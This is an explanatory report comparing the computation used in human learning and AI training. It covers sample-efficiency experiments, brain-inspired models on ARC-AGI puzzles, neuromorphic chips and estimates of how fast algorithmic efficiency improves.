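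In 2024, entries that used more computation tended to score higher, often by going over the text many times, and the organisers introduced the ten-pass limit partly for that reason. In 2025, with the limit in place, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong link between computation and score in either Strict track. The best entries changed the model's design or its training task. The Strict-Small winner on language tasks, for instance, was trained on the words it predicted least accurately. But the 2024 winner's method, which trains one model both to continue a text and to fill in missing words, scored 63.0 in Strict under the new limit, higher than the 2025 winner's 58.4.

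Even the larger BabyLM models use very little computation. When the organisers reran the 2024 method, they used a model with about 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens. That takes 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or four hours on an RTX 5090. If a child's brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, the middle estimate, it does over 250,000 times as much computation in its first ten years. So the models may need a better algorithm, or they may only need more computation on the same text.

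### The computation in a human lifetime

The same reasoning gives a rough figure for training a human-level AI, if it had to do as much computing as a brain does while growing up:

training compute ≈ brain operations per second × 10⁹ seconds

A billion seconds is about 32 years. The range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second then gives the following figures:

| Learner | Computation | Time on one RTX 5090 at 16 bits |
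|---|---|---|
| Brain, low estimate | 10²² FLOP | 4 years |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 120 years |
| Brain, middle estimate | 10²⁴ FLOP | 380 years |
| Brain, high estimate | 10²⁶ FLOP | 38,000 years |
| Usual upper limit for Anthropic's frontier models | 10²⁶ FLOP | 38,000 years |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 190,000 years |

At the middle estimate, a person uses about three times as much computation as GPT-3's training did, on roughly a thousandth as many words. The brain does 3 × 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per word, several thousand times the roughly 1.4 × 10¹² that GPT-3's training took. Much of the brain's work has nothing to do with language, but the language areas alone, at about a tenth of the total, would still do hundreds of times as much computation per word as GPT-3's training.

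People are much more capable than GPT-3, so today's frontier is the better comparison. The middle estimate is 100 times below Anthropic's limit and 500 times below Grok 4. That would be a large saving, but far smaller than the 35,000-fold or greater difference in words, because the brain uses so much more computation per word. The gaming card would still need centuries. Training at home becomes realistic only at the low estimate, which is close to Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10²² FLOP.

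Even if it calculated with 4-bit numbers throughout, a gaming card would need nearly 50 years for the 10²⁴ operations that a lifetime's learning might take. A data centre could shorten this by giving different experiences to thousands of copies and merging what they learned, which is roughly how training works today. Nobody knows how well merging would work with a brain-like method. Some things also have to be learned in order, such as multiplication before advanced algebra. If most learning were like that, a data centre would lose some of its training advantage, but it could still run a single learner much faster than a gaming card could.

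### Buying ability with computation instead of data

If the brain learns more from each word by processing it more, a language model might do the same. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, using 200 million tokens of web text and no fixed limit on computation. The obvious ways to use more computation, repeating the text and enlarging the model, soon failed. With too many repetitions, the model began to memorise the text and got worse at predicting new text. Enlarging the model eventually made it worse too, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

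Much stronger regularisation solved the problem. Regularisation penalises large parameter values, which discourages a model from memorising. The best penalty for the largest models was over 30 times the usual one. With the penalty tuned, bigger models were better again:

loss = 0.05 ÷ N^1.02 + 3.43

N is the number of parameters in billions. The formula implies that even an infinitely large model would only reach a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best model without the stronger penalty. An ensemble of just three models with 300 million parameters each got below 3.43. The models in an ensemble learn the same text separately, from different random starting points, and their predictions are then combined. One explanation is that each model learns different patterns in the text, so the group captures more of them.

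Kim and colleagues trained an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models to a loss that the standard method would need 3.75 times as much text to match. They estimate that unlimited computation would raise this to 5.17 times. Each model was trained for about 16 passes over the text, so training all five took about 80 times as much computation as training one for a single pass.

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a public contest that takes this further. Entrants get 100 million tokens of FineWeb, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. In the track without a tight time limit, the record loss fell from 3.402 in February to 3.001 in late April. The April run took 68 hours on 32 H100s, over 20,000 times the computation a small standard model needs for one pass through the text.

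According to *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026), a loss of about 3.00 corresponds to a twelvefold saving in data. Standard training on twelve times as much text would take 12 times the computation with a model of the same size, or 144 times if the model grew in proportion to the text. Even on the second assumption, the record run used over 100 times as much computation as standard training on the larger amount of text would have needed.

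Mandal and colleagues also found a way to build an ensemble with less computation. They take all the models from one long training run instead of training each from scratch. During the run, they repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the parameters, and save a copy of the model each time the rate is low. Each copy also learns to match the predictions of the copy before it. At the end, they work out how much weight each copy should get in the pooled prediction. With about 56 passes over the text, this method matched an ordinary ensemble that used 256.

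| Method | Text | Passes, all models together | Saving in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1.4-billion-parameter model, strong regularisation (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million tokens | 8 | 2.1-fold |
| Five such models | 200 million tokens | about 80 | 3.75-fold |
| Eight 1.8-billion-parameter models (Mandal and colleagues) | 100 million tokens | 256 | about 10-fold |
| Copies saved during two long runs | 100 million tokens | 256 | about 12-fold |
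| The same method, continued for longer | 100 million tokens | 960 | about 12.9-fold |

The two groups measured the savings against different standard methods, so only rows from the same group are strictly comparable. Within each group, the returns diminish quickly. Going from 256 passes to 960 nearly quadrupled the computation but raised the saving only from 12-fold to 12.9-fold. Simple repetition stops helping much sooner. Mandal and colleagues cite earlier research in which repeated text was nearly as useful as new text for about four passes and then lost its value.

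Better methods can also save data without using more computation. One track of the Slowrun contest limits each run to an hour on eight H100s, and the record loss on that track fell from 3.402 to 3.195 in two months. In early March, reaching a similar loss had taken about seven hours on the same hardware. Progress this fast is common when a contest is new and people are still trying the easy improvements, but these gains came from ideas and tuning, which home users can copy for free.

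How much extra computation is needed to make up for less data also depends on what the model is learning. Kim and colleagues took a Llama model with 3 billion parameters that had finished its general training, and trained eight copies of it, each for three passes over 4 billion tokens from a collection of mathematical text. Together the copies averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, slightly better than the 39.2% of a model trained on the collection's full 73 billion tokens. Counting repeats, the eight copies processed 96 billion tokens, so the ensemble needed much less text but probably saved little or no computation.

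None of these experiments comes close to human sample efficiency. The largest data saving measured on general text is about 13-fold, and the models are still weak. Kim and colleagues saw similar savings with up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect them to continue beyond that, but frontier models are trained on ten thousand times as many.

### Which savings would reach a home computer

Suppose a new method let a model with 27 billion parameters learn all it needed from one pass over 100 million words, about 133 million tokens. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this would take 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. An RTX 5090 could do that in three days, provided the PC had enough memory for the training. In a year the card could do about 120 times as much, so a home user could use a method that did up to 120 times the usual computation on each word.

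Byrnes's estimate of 2 × 10²² FLOP is about 900 times the usual computation per word, and the middle estimate for the brain is about 46,000 times. A sample-efficient algorithm would let people train at home only if it used much less computation per word than the brain seems to. Such an algorithm could exist, but evidence that people learn from little text can't show that it does.

Methods that replace data with computation mostly help developers with data centres, who are running short of text. Kim and colleagues estimate that each year web text grows by 3%, while the computation developers use for the initial stage of training grows fourfold. A home user already has more text than the card could ever process, because FineWeb is free to download.

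Home users can still benefit from the result. Running an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation as running one, and the best version of Mandal and colleagues' method pools 128 copies, which would take up about 115 GB even at 4 bits per parameter. But Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained one small model on both that text and the original text. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage and took an eighth of the computation to run. A company could do the heavy computation once and release a model that fits on a gaming card.

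Methods that need a lot of computation per word are practical at home when there is very little text to learn from. For example, training a 1.8-billion-parameter model on a million words of someone's own notes, letters and work documents, with 256 passes through the text, would take 3.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about half a day on an RTX 5090. A model of that size is close to the largest the card can train by the standard method, so a home assistant trained this way would have to be small or train only some of its parameters.

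## What brain-inspired models and chips have achieved so far

Several groups have tried to build better learners by copying some feature of the brain, in software or in a chip. Judging their results requires knowing which feature they copied, how large the system was, what they compared it with, how general the task was, and what outsiders found when they tested it. Most of the best-known results come from one family of tests, the ARC-AGI puzzles.

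Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. A hidden rule, such as "keep only the cells that both halves have filled in", turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid with every cell correct, usually within two attempts. ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019 and the harder ARC-AGI-2 from 2025. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that crowd-workers averaged 64% on the public test puzzles of the first version. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that every puzzle in the second was solved by at least two ordinary people. The puzzles require almost no knowledge, so a very small model can attempt them, but a good score is little evidence that it could write a program or hold a conversation.

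### A small network applied many times

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2025) reported that its model, HRM, scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1 with 27 million parameters, a thousandth as many as Qwen3.6-27B. OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 34.5%. HRM was trained on about 1,000 puzzles and no text.

HRM consists of two small networks, one fast and one slow. Each keeps updating a list of numbers called its hidden state. The fast network updates twice, then the slow one updates once using the result, and the cycle repeats. The model then produces a draft answer and starts another round from where it left off, up to 16 times. Its designers borrowed the brain's hierarchy of areas, the different speeds at which those areas work, and the feedback loops between them, but they don't claim that the two networks correspond to particular brain rhythms.

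HRM reuses the same few layers, which makes it effectively 384 layers deep. This takes more arithmetic but less memory than storing separate layers, which suits a gaming card because it has arithmetic capacity to spare but is short of memory. HRM's parameters take up 54 MB at 16 bits, small enough to stay in the RTX 5090's on-chip cache, so the card can apply them hundreds of times without waiting for its main memory. If this also worked for general reasoning, data centres would lose much of their advantage in running models.

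### What happened when others took it apart

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested HRM on puzzles it keeps off the internet. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports scores of 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The foundation called the first score impressive for such a small model. That score was nine points lower than HRM's score on the public puzzles, which is a somewhat large drop, but a model that had only memorised the public puzzles would probably have fallen to 10% or less.

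The team then changed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. An untuned, ordinary transformer of the same size scored within about five points of HRM when it replaced the two brain-inspired networks. The repeated rounds of refinement mattered much more. A second round added 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled the score. Most of that benefit came from using the rounds during training. A model trained with 16 rounds but allowed only one when it answered still beat a model trained with one round by more than 15 points.

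HRM's 1,000 training examples were 960 puzzles, each in up to 1,000 rotated, flipped or recoloured versions, so it saw closer to a million. Of the 960, 400 were the test puzzles themselves, with the answers to the final grids removed. Training on them was fair, since anyone solving a puzzle may study its examples. But HRM learned most of its skill from those 400 puzzles. When ARC Prize trained the model on them alone, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full set.

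HRM also can't attempt a puzzle it hasn't trained on. When it answers, it gets only the new grid and a label for the puzzle, not the example pairs, so it must already have learned which rule goes with that label. A language model reads the examples in its prompt and applies the rule without further training. In the comparison with o3-mini, therefore, only HRM had been trained on the test puzzles' own examples.

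Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, then built a simpler version with better scores. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, describes, has 7 million parameters in a single two-layer network. It keeps track of the question *x*, its current answer *y* and some working notes *z*, all as lists of numbers. In each cycle it does the following:

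z ← network(x, y, z), six times

y ← network(y, z), once

TRM runs three cycles per round for up to 16 rounds, for an effective depth of up to 672 layers. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

TRM improved on HRM partly by dropping features that HRM's designers had defended as brain-like. HRM calculated each correction to its parameters from the last step only, because its designers doubted that a brain could trace an error back through many steps. Jolicoeur-Martineau traced errors back through a whole cycle in TRM, and accuracy on a set of very hard Sudokus rose from 56.5% to 87.4%. TRM also replaced HRM's separate fast and slow networks with a single network. A version that kept them separate scored 82.4%. The only brain-like feature left is the feedback loop, which engineers have used in networks for decades.

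Even the loop may contribute less on ARC than it seems. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that TRM reaches most of its accuracy at the first step. Voting across many altered copies of each puzzle adds about 11 points, and giving the model a wrong puzzle label reduces its score to zero. An ordinary transformer can do about as well. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small one from scratch in an hour and a half on an RTX 5090, also using the examples from the test puzzles. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

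The best comparison so far is *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026), which retrained the main models on the same data and gave them the same tests. One was the *Universal Reasoning Model* (URM, 2025), which extends TRM by mixing information between neighbouring cells.

| Model | Parameters | Very hard Sudokus | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
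| Plain network, no repetition | not given | 18.3% | 33.5% | 1.7% |
| HRM | 27 million | 50.0% | 40.3% | 4.2% |
| TRM | 7 million | 87.4% | 44.6% | 2.5% |
| URM | 7 million | 77.6% | 53.3% | 7.5% |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues' model | 13.6 million | 98.4% | 59.5% | 11.7% |

Repetition helps enormously on Sudoku, where a solver has to try many possibilities, and less on ARC. In a separate experiment with equal numbers of parameters, splitting the network into fast and slow parts helped slightly on some tasks and hurt on others. Most of the new model's improvement came from keeping the repeated updates stable and choosing how far back to trace errors. The new model scored 71% on arithmetic puzzles with answers outside its training range, compared with 36% for the best earlier model.

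Small recursive models have become much better in a little over a year, and part of that improvement carries over to problems they weren't trained for. But they are still specialists. Shakhvalieva and colleagues suggest that a language model could call on one as a tool for a narrow problem, which seems more likely than small recursive models replacing language models.

### The system that cost 11 times less than an OpenAI model

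In August 2026, the AI company Pathway released results for BDH-CQ, a model with 150 million parameters. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reported that it cost up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model. The figure comes from Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*. Their model scored 29.5% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and took 0.85 seconds per puzzle on an H200, a data-centre chip that rents for about $3 an hour:

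0.85 ÷ 3,600 × $3 ≈ $0.0007 per puzzle

OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna, at its lowest effort setting, scored 34.2% at $0.04 per puzzle. OpenAI later cut the model's price by 80%, which lowers the cost to $0.008 per puzzle, about 11 times Pathway's.

The arithmetic is right, but it compares the rental cost of a chip with the price OpenAI charges, which also has to cover the company's other costs and any profit. Luna can also write code, translate and answer questions about history, while Pathway trained BDH-CQ on ARC-style puzzles. Vakde's small transformer is a fairer comparison. It scored 14 points higher than BDH-CQ, and its total cost of 67 cents, including training, works out at $0.0017 for each of the 400 public test puzzles. BDH-CQ is still cheaper per puzzle if its training cost is excluded.

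BDH-CQ's more interesting achievement is overcoming the main limitation of HRM and TRM. It doesn't train on the test puzzles and needs no labels. It reads the examples one after another, updating a fixed-size memory as it goes, and then works on the new grid by repeatedly revising a hidden state. It can therefore attempt a puzzle it has never seen, as a person would. Engdahl and colleagues call the underlying design "brain-inspired but not brain-imitative". They took the ideas of local interaction, sparse activity and a constantly changing memory from biology.

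The model could sort up to five coloured bars by height almost perfectly after seeing examples with two to four bars, but with eight bars it got only 1 of 24 right. In a follow-up test, adding one example with eight bars raised the score from 0 to 13 out of 24. The model seems to learn a rule from examples about as complex as the problem it is given, and often can't extend the rule to much more complex problems.

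Nobody outside Pathway can yet tell how much the brain-inspired parts contribute. The company keeps the model's dimensions, update rules and full training recipe secret, and the paper doesn't compare the model with a transformer trained on the same puzzles. An outside audit reproduced the score, but the auditors are co-authors of the paper and had no access to the parameters. The score is also for public puzzles, and ARC Prize verifies only results on its hidden ones, according to its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

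A program without a neural network can also achieve a low cost per puzzle. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes one that searches for short rules that explain the examples. It scored 13.3% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 for $0.000035 each, a twentieth of BDH-CQ's cost on a harder test. Its design draws partly on a theory of how the brain shares information among its parts, but mostly on ordinary search.

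### Language models on the same puzzles

When TRM came out, it scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 4.9%. In the 2026 ARC Prize contest, whose results came out on 4 December, four teams passed 85% on the same test and the winner scored 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The winning score a year earlier was 24%. The best recursive model in Shakhvalieva and colleagues' comparison scored only about 12%.

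One of the top entries, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), used a language model on modest hardware. Frieder started from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, removed some of its experts, stored the rest at three bits per parameter and retrained the model to make up for the lost precision. Copies of the model then wrote and tested small programs that might reproduce the examples, and another copy checked and revised their answers. The entry scored 87.2% within a twelve-hour limit on four L4s, small data-centre chips with 24 GB of memory each.

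At three bits each, 176 billion parameters take up 66 GB, twice what an RTX 5090 holds, though removing experts reduces the total. Even so, the system is far closer to a home computer than to a frontier data centre. It relies on shrinking a transformer that someone else had trained at great expense, and as the title suggests, Frieder credits many separate improvements rather than one idea.

Very small models are still improving. Faisal also mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.7% on the contest's public leaderboard. That is higher than the previous year's winning score of 24%, although the two scores come from different sets of puzzles.

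### Spikes and learning on the job

We can't tell from puzzle solvers whether a brain-like design would work for language. SpikingBrain, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is probably the largest attempt to use spiking neurons in a language model. A spiking neuron stays silent until its accumulated input reaches a threshold, then sends a pulse, or spike. On a suitable chip, silent neurons use almost no energy. Spiking networks are hard to train because the standard method relies on small changes to parameters producing small changes in the output, but a spike either happens or doesn't. Lee and Hosangadi (2026), in *LIFE*, list this difficulty among the main limitations of spiking networks, along with lower accuracy when there are few neurons.

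Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain Technical Report*, avoided most of the problem by starting from a trained transformer. They took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, replaced its attention mechanism with one that needs less computation, converted its signals to spikes and trained it on about 150 billion more tokens. They also built a model with 76 billion parameters. The smaller model did somewhat worse than the original on standard tests, but started answering a 4-million-token input over 100 times faster. That speed comes mainly from the replacement attention mechanism, which other developers use without spikes.

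SpikingBrain built on what Qwen2.5 had already learned from 18 trillion tokens, so its own 150 billion tokens of training are not evidence that a spiking model can learn language from less data. About 69% of its spike signals were zero, which would save energy on a chip that skips zeros. The team trained and ran the model on ordinary GPUs, so the energy saving is an estimate.

Byrnes thinks a human-level AI would have to keep learning after its training ends. Lee and Hosangadi, of Nokia Bell Labs, note that spiking networks can help a model to learn new things without forgetting old ones. They propose a system that would keep learning while it managed a data centre. It would have a short-term memory for the current task, a record of past events, a store of lasting facts and a library of procedures that have worked before. When a service slowed down, the system would look up similar incidents,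 try a remedy and save the outcome. Its operators could also use the record of past events to retrain the language model at its centre, but the system could learn without this. A home user could therefore, in principle, build something similar around any open-weight model.

Without retraining, such a system learns by taking notes. Byrnes doubts that notes can replace changes to the model itself, but Frieder's system for ARC-AGI-3, the test with unfamiliar games, provides some evidence that they can accomplish a lot. As it played, the agent recorded confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files that it consulted later. It scored 75.6% running on a single workstation card, with no training on the test games. None of the brain-inspired systems here has a comparable result.

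### Chips that keep memory beside the arithmetic

A conventional chip stores a model's parameters in one place and does the arithmetic in another, so it uses energy to move them. Cannell estimates that fetching a bit from a centimetre away takes 10⁻¹² joules. To run Qwen3.6-27B at 4 bits per parameter, the chip has to fetch about 10¹¹ bits for every token, which takes 0.1 joules at that distance. If each of the 54 billion operations per token took a thousandth of the energy needed to fetch one bit, they would use only 0.00005 joules in total. On these figures, moving the parameters uses 2,000 times as much energy as calculating with them. A chip that stored each parameter next to the circuit that uses it would save nearly all the energy used to move them.

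Data centres already avoid much of this fetching by sharing each fetch from memory among many conversations, but a home computer running a single conversation has to do all of it. Chips with memory beside the arithmetic circuits could therefore help a home computer more than a data centre, which is true of few other improvements.

Neuromorphic chips, which are modelled on the brain, have so far run only small language models. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) describes a 370-million-parameter model adapted to a chip whose artificial neurons send signals only when there is something to pass on. In preliminary results, it produced text up to three times as fast as a similar transformer on a small GPU, using half the energy. That is useful for a battery-powered device, but halving energy use is a small step towards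 the efficiency of the brain, which may be 17 to 140 times as efficient as a gaming card.

IBM describes its NorthPole chip as brain-inspired. The chip keeps all its parameters in its own memory, though it doesn't use spikes. In 2025, IBM reported that a rack of 288 NorthPole cards ran three copies of a language model with 8 billion parameters, one of the largest models anyone has run on hardware of this kind. Each user got a new token every 2.8 milliseconds, or about 357 per second, and the rack drew 30 kilowatts.

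The bandwidth formula gives an RTX 5090 a ceiling of 448 tokens per second when it runs an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. IBM's rack is designed to keep up that pace for many people at once, so a single user would gain no speed from it. The rack also needs up to 96 cards for each copy of the model, because memory on the processor takes up far more silicon than the separate memory chips on a graphics card. At the same ratio, a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 300 cards. Unless someone finds much denser memory that can sit beside the arithmetic circuits, chips like this will save energy in data centres and small devices long before they replace the gaming card.

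### What investors have paid for

Investors are betting that somebody will do better. They put $500 million into Flourish in 2026 and $475 million into Unconventional AI, a chip start-up, in December 2025. Unconventional AI says it aims to build a computer as energy-efficient as biology, but the size of the investment is not evidence that it can.

Pathway (2026) has at least published a score, but a result on one kind of puzzle is weak support for its claim of "opening a whole new territory in terms of intelligence per dollar". The company's best evidence on language is from 2025, when its researchers reported that BDH, the design behind BDH-CQ, matched a GPT-2-style transformer trained on the same data at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. This is close to the test the field needs, with a general task and a proper baseline. But GPT-2's design dates from 2019, and matching it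 doesn't suggest savings large enough to make home training possible.

Half a billion dollars would fund a fair test at a much larger scale. An investment that large would also give a company a strong reason to keep a successful method secret, so home users might wait years to benefit even if one of these approaches works.

### Whether neuroscience still has something to teach

Many neuroscientists think AI research has barely begun to learn from the brain. Zador and colleagues note that the artificial neuron, the layered networks that recognise images and, more loosely, the attention mechanism in transformers all drew on findings about the brain. They name three weaknesses that they don't expect scale alone to fix. AI systems perform poorly in the physical world, and none can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. They stop learning when their training ends, whereas a doctor improves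 with every patient. They also use far too much energy and data.

Zador and colleagues want researchers to work on robots whose bodies and controllers develop together, systems that learn by predicting the results of their own actions, and networks that learn at several speeds at once. They also argue that neuroscience can now offer engineers much more detail than it could in earlier generations. Researchers have mapped every connection in a fruit fly's brain and can record thousands of neurons at the same time. Zador and colleagues want alternatives ready when transformers reach their limits, "in three years or in fifteen", and accept that scaling may keep producing gains until then.

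The record so far is a reason not to expect much from copying the brain. HRM's hierarchy proved unnecessary, and replacing its brain-like training rule with the standard one improved the results. SpikingBrain began as a transformer. Meanwhile, transformers have gained some brain-like features for engineering reasons. Mixture-of-experts models activate only a small part of themselves for each token, much as the brain does. Reasoning models go over a problem repeatedly by writing out intermediate steps, and researchers have begun to build language models that repeat layers, as HRM does. A useful idea from the brain is likely to end up in transformers, so data centres could use it too.

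This record should lower confidence that copying one visible feature of the brain will produce a large saving. It is weaker evidence against Byrnes, who is waiting for a learning algorithm that nobody has identified yet and that, as far as anyone can tell, none of these systems contains. The largest saving that outsiders have confirmed is in the size of models that solve one kind of puzzle, and an ordinary transformer trained on a gaming card achieves most of that saving too.

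## How fast efficiency improves, and whether small machines share the gains

Language models have become much more efficient without copying the brain, but estimates of the pace range from about twofold to 60-fold a year. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things: the computation needed to train a model to a given ability, the price of using it, and the number of parameters it needs. These can fall at very different rates. A price cut at an AI company may not help people who run models at home. They need training to take less computation if they train a model themselves, and fewer parameters or shorter answers if they download one.

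### The computation needed for training

For years, the standard estimate came from Ho and colleagues (2024). According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), they compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain each year, close to the rate in the meek-models argument, and about 22,000-fold over the whole period. But budgets grew while methods improved, so it is hard to tell from historical data which of the two made models better. One critic thinks correcting for this would reduce the total gain about tenfold.

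Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, used experiments instead. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models with different combinations of the two, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, which an RTX 5090 could do in a day and a half. At that size, the newest text reduced the computation needed 12-fold compared with the oldest, and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. Most of the gain came from choosing better web pages. The 2019 collection contained pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, while the 2025 collection used a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

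The 60-fold-a-year figure measures catch-up progress, meaning how fast the computation needed for an ability falls once somebody has reached it. The calculation combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with Intelligence Index scores for models from 2023 to 2025. For each score, it tracks the least computation that any model had needed to reach it by each date. A weighted average over the score levels gives 57-fold a year, but the median is 16-fold, and individual levels range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Because the results are so scattered, the data support only a rough estimate of about 20-fold a year, give or take a factor of ten.

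Real models sometimes improve this fast. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with about a tenth of the training computation. Part of the gain comes from the newer model writing many more tokens before it answers, which moves computation from training to inference. Developers may also have tuned later models to the tests, or trained them on the outputs of earlier models whose own training the calculation leaves out. Ho and colleagues looked only at initial training, so their slower rate and the faster catch-up rate could both be right.

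### The price of an answer

In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) found that the price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026) give an example in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on PhD-level science questions at about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question.

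How fast the price falls depends on how new the ability is. When a model first reaches a score, the price of matching it falls 75-fold a year, but two years later it falls only 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall is a shrinking profit margin, which doesn't make a model more efficient to run at home.

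Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the causes. They used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and fitted an equation of this form:

log(price) = a + b × log(s ÷ (1 − s)) + c × t

Here the price is the cost of running a whole test, s is the share of questions the model gets right, and t is time in years. The value of c shows how fast the price changes at a fixed score. Among the best-value models, prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

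To exclude profit margins, they repeated the analysis with open-weight models, which any company can host and which therefore sell at close to cost. They then divided the annual price fall by the improvement in hardware, about 1.3-fold a year. They attribute the remaining fall, about 3-fold a year, to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. Tadepalli gives the 90% range for the science questions as 1.5- to 6.8-fold. Home computers can also benefit from these improvements, except that mixture-of-experts designs don't save memory.

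*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower fall. Its index of 21,024 listed prices, adjusted for model quality, fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about twofold. Much of the difference is probably because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest way to reach each score, whereas Zhu's index covers the whole market. The result also depends on the choice of tests. When Zhu excluded tests whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the index moved by 0.49 log points a year.

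Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. If a new model needs ten times as many tokens to solve a problem, a home user's gaming card takes ten times as long, however little the tokens cost in a data centre.

### The number of parameters

According to the densing law, which Osman used for his forecast, the number of parameters needed to reach a given score falls about 11-fold a year. *The New Moore's Law* reports a similar figure, a 142-fold fall in two years, but only for a single threshold. Of the three rates, the 11-fold annual rate has the weakest evidence because it depends heavily on scores in short tests.

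| What falls | Source | Fall per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, 2012–2023 | Ho and colleagues | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Training compute, small runs, 2019–2025 | Patel and Han | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| Training compute, catch-up, 2023–2025 | Epoch AI's compute data with Intelligence Index scores | about 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Cheapest price for a given score | Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | 7 to 19, depending on the test |
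| Price, without hardware gains or profit margins | Gundlach and colleagues | about 3-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Quality-adjusted price, whole market | Zhu | about 2-fold | not given |
| Parameters for a given score | Densing law | about 11-fold | not given |

Tadepalli pools four estimates of algorithmic progress, giving half the weight to the price-based one, and finds a 2.5-fold improvement a year (range 1.5 to 7.5). That is a reasonable central figure for gains from better methods alone. But according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

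### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

An average rate of improvement doesn't show who benefits. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs and small transformers with and without individual innovations, such as new ways of encoding word order or adjusting parameters during training, to measure how much compute each one saved. Most made less than a twofold difference. All the changes since the LSTM, including the transformer itself, together reduced compute 7.9-fold, although multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7-fold. Even with other researchers' estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens, the total stayed below 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

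Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing gain appears only in large training runs. They describe the gain from a new method by a function f(C), defined so that:

new method with C ÷ f(C) FLOP = old method with C FLOP

If f(C) is always 2, everyone saves half their computation. If f(C) rises with C, a developer with a large budget saves a larger proportion than one with a small budget.

They found two innovations that help more in larger training runs. One is the transformer, which they estimate had about a 77-fold advantage over the LSTM at 2017 budgets. The other is a 2022 correction to how developers divided computation between larger models and more text. Earlier advice had favoured larger models too strongly, which reduced efficiency slightly in small runs and much more in large ones.

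Extrapolated to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the efficiency gain since 2012 is 3,360-fold. The transformer contributes a factor of 352, the correction 3.7 and everything else about 2.6. The transformer and the correction both depend on scale, and together they account for more than 10 of the nearly 12 doublings. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, which is less than chips improved over a similar period.

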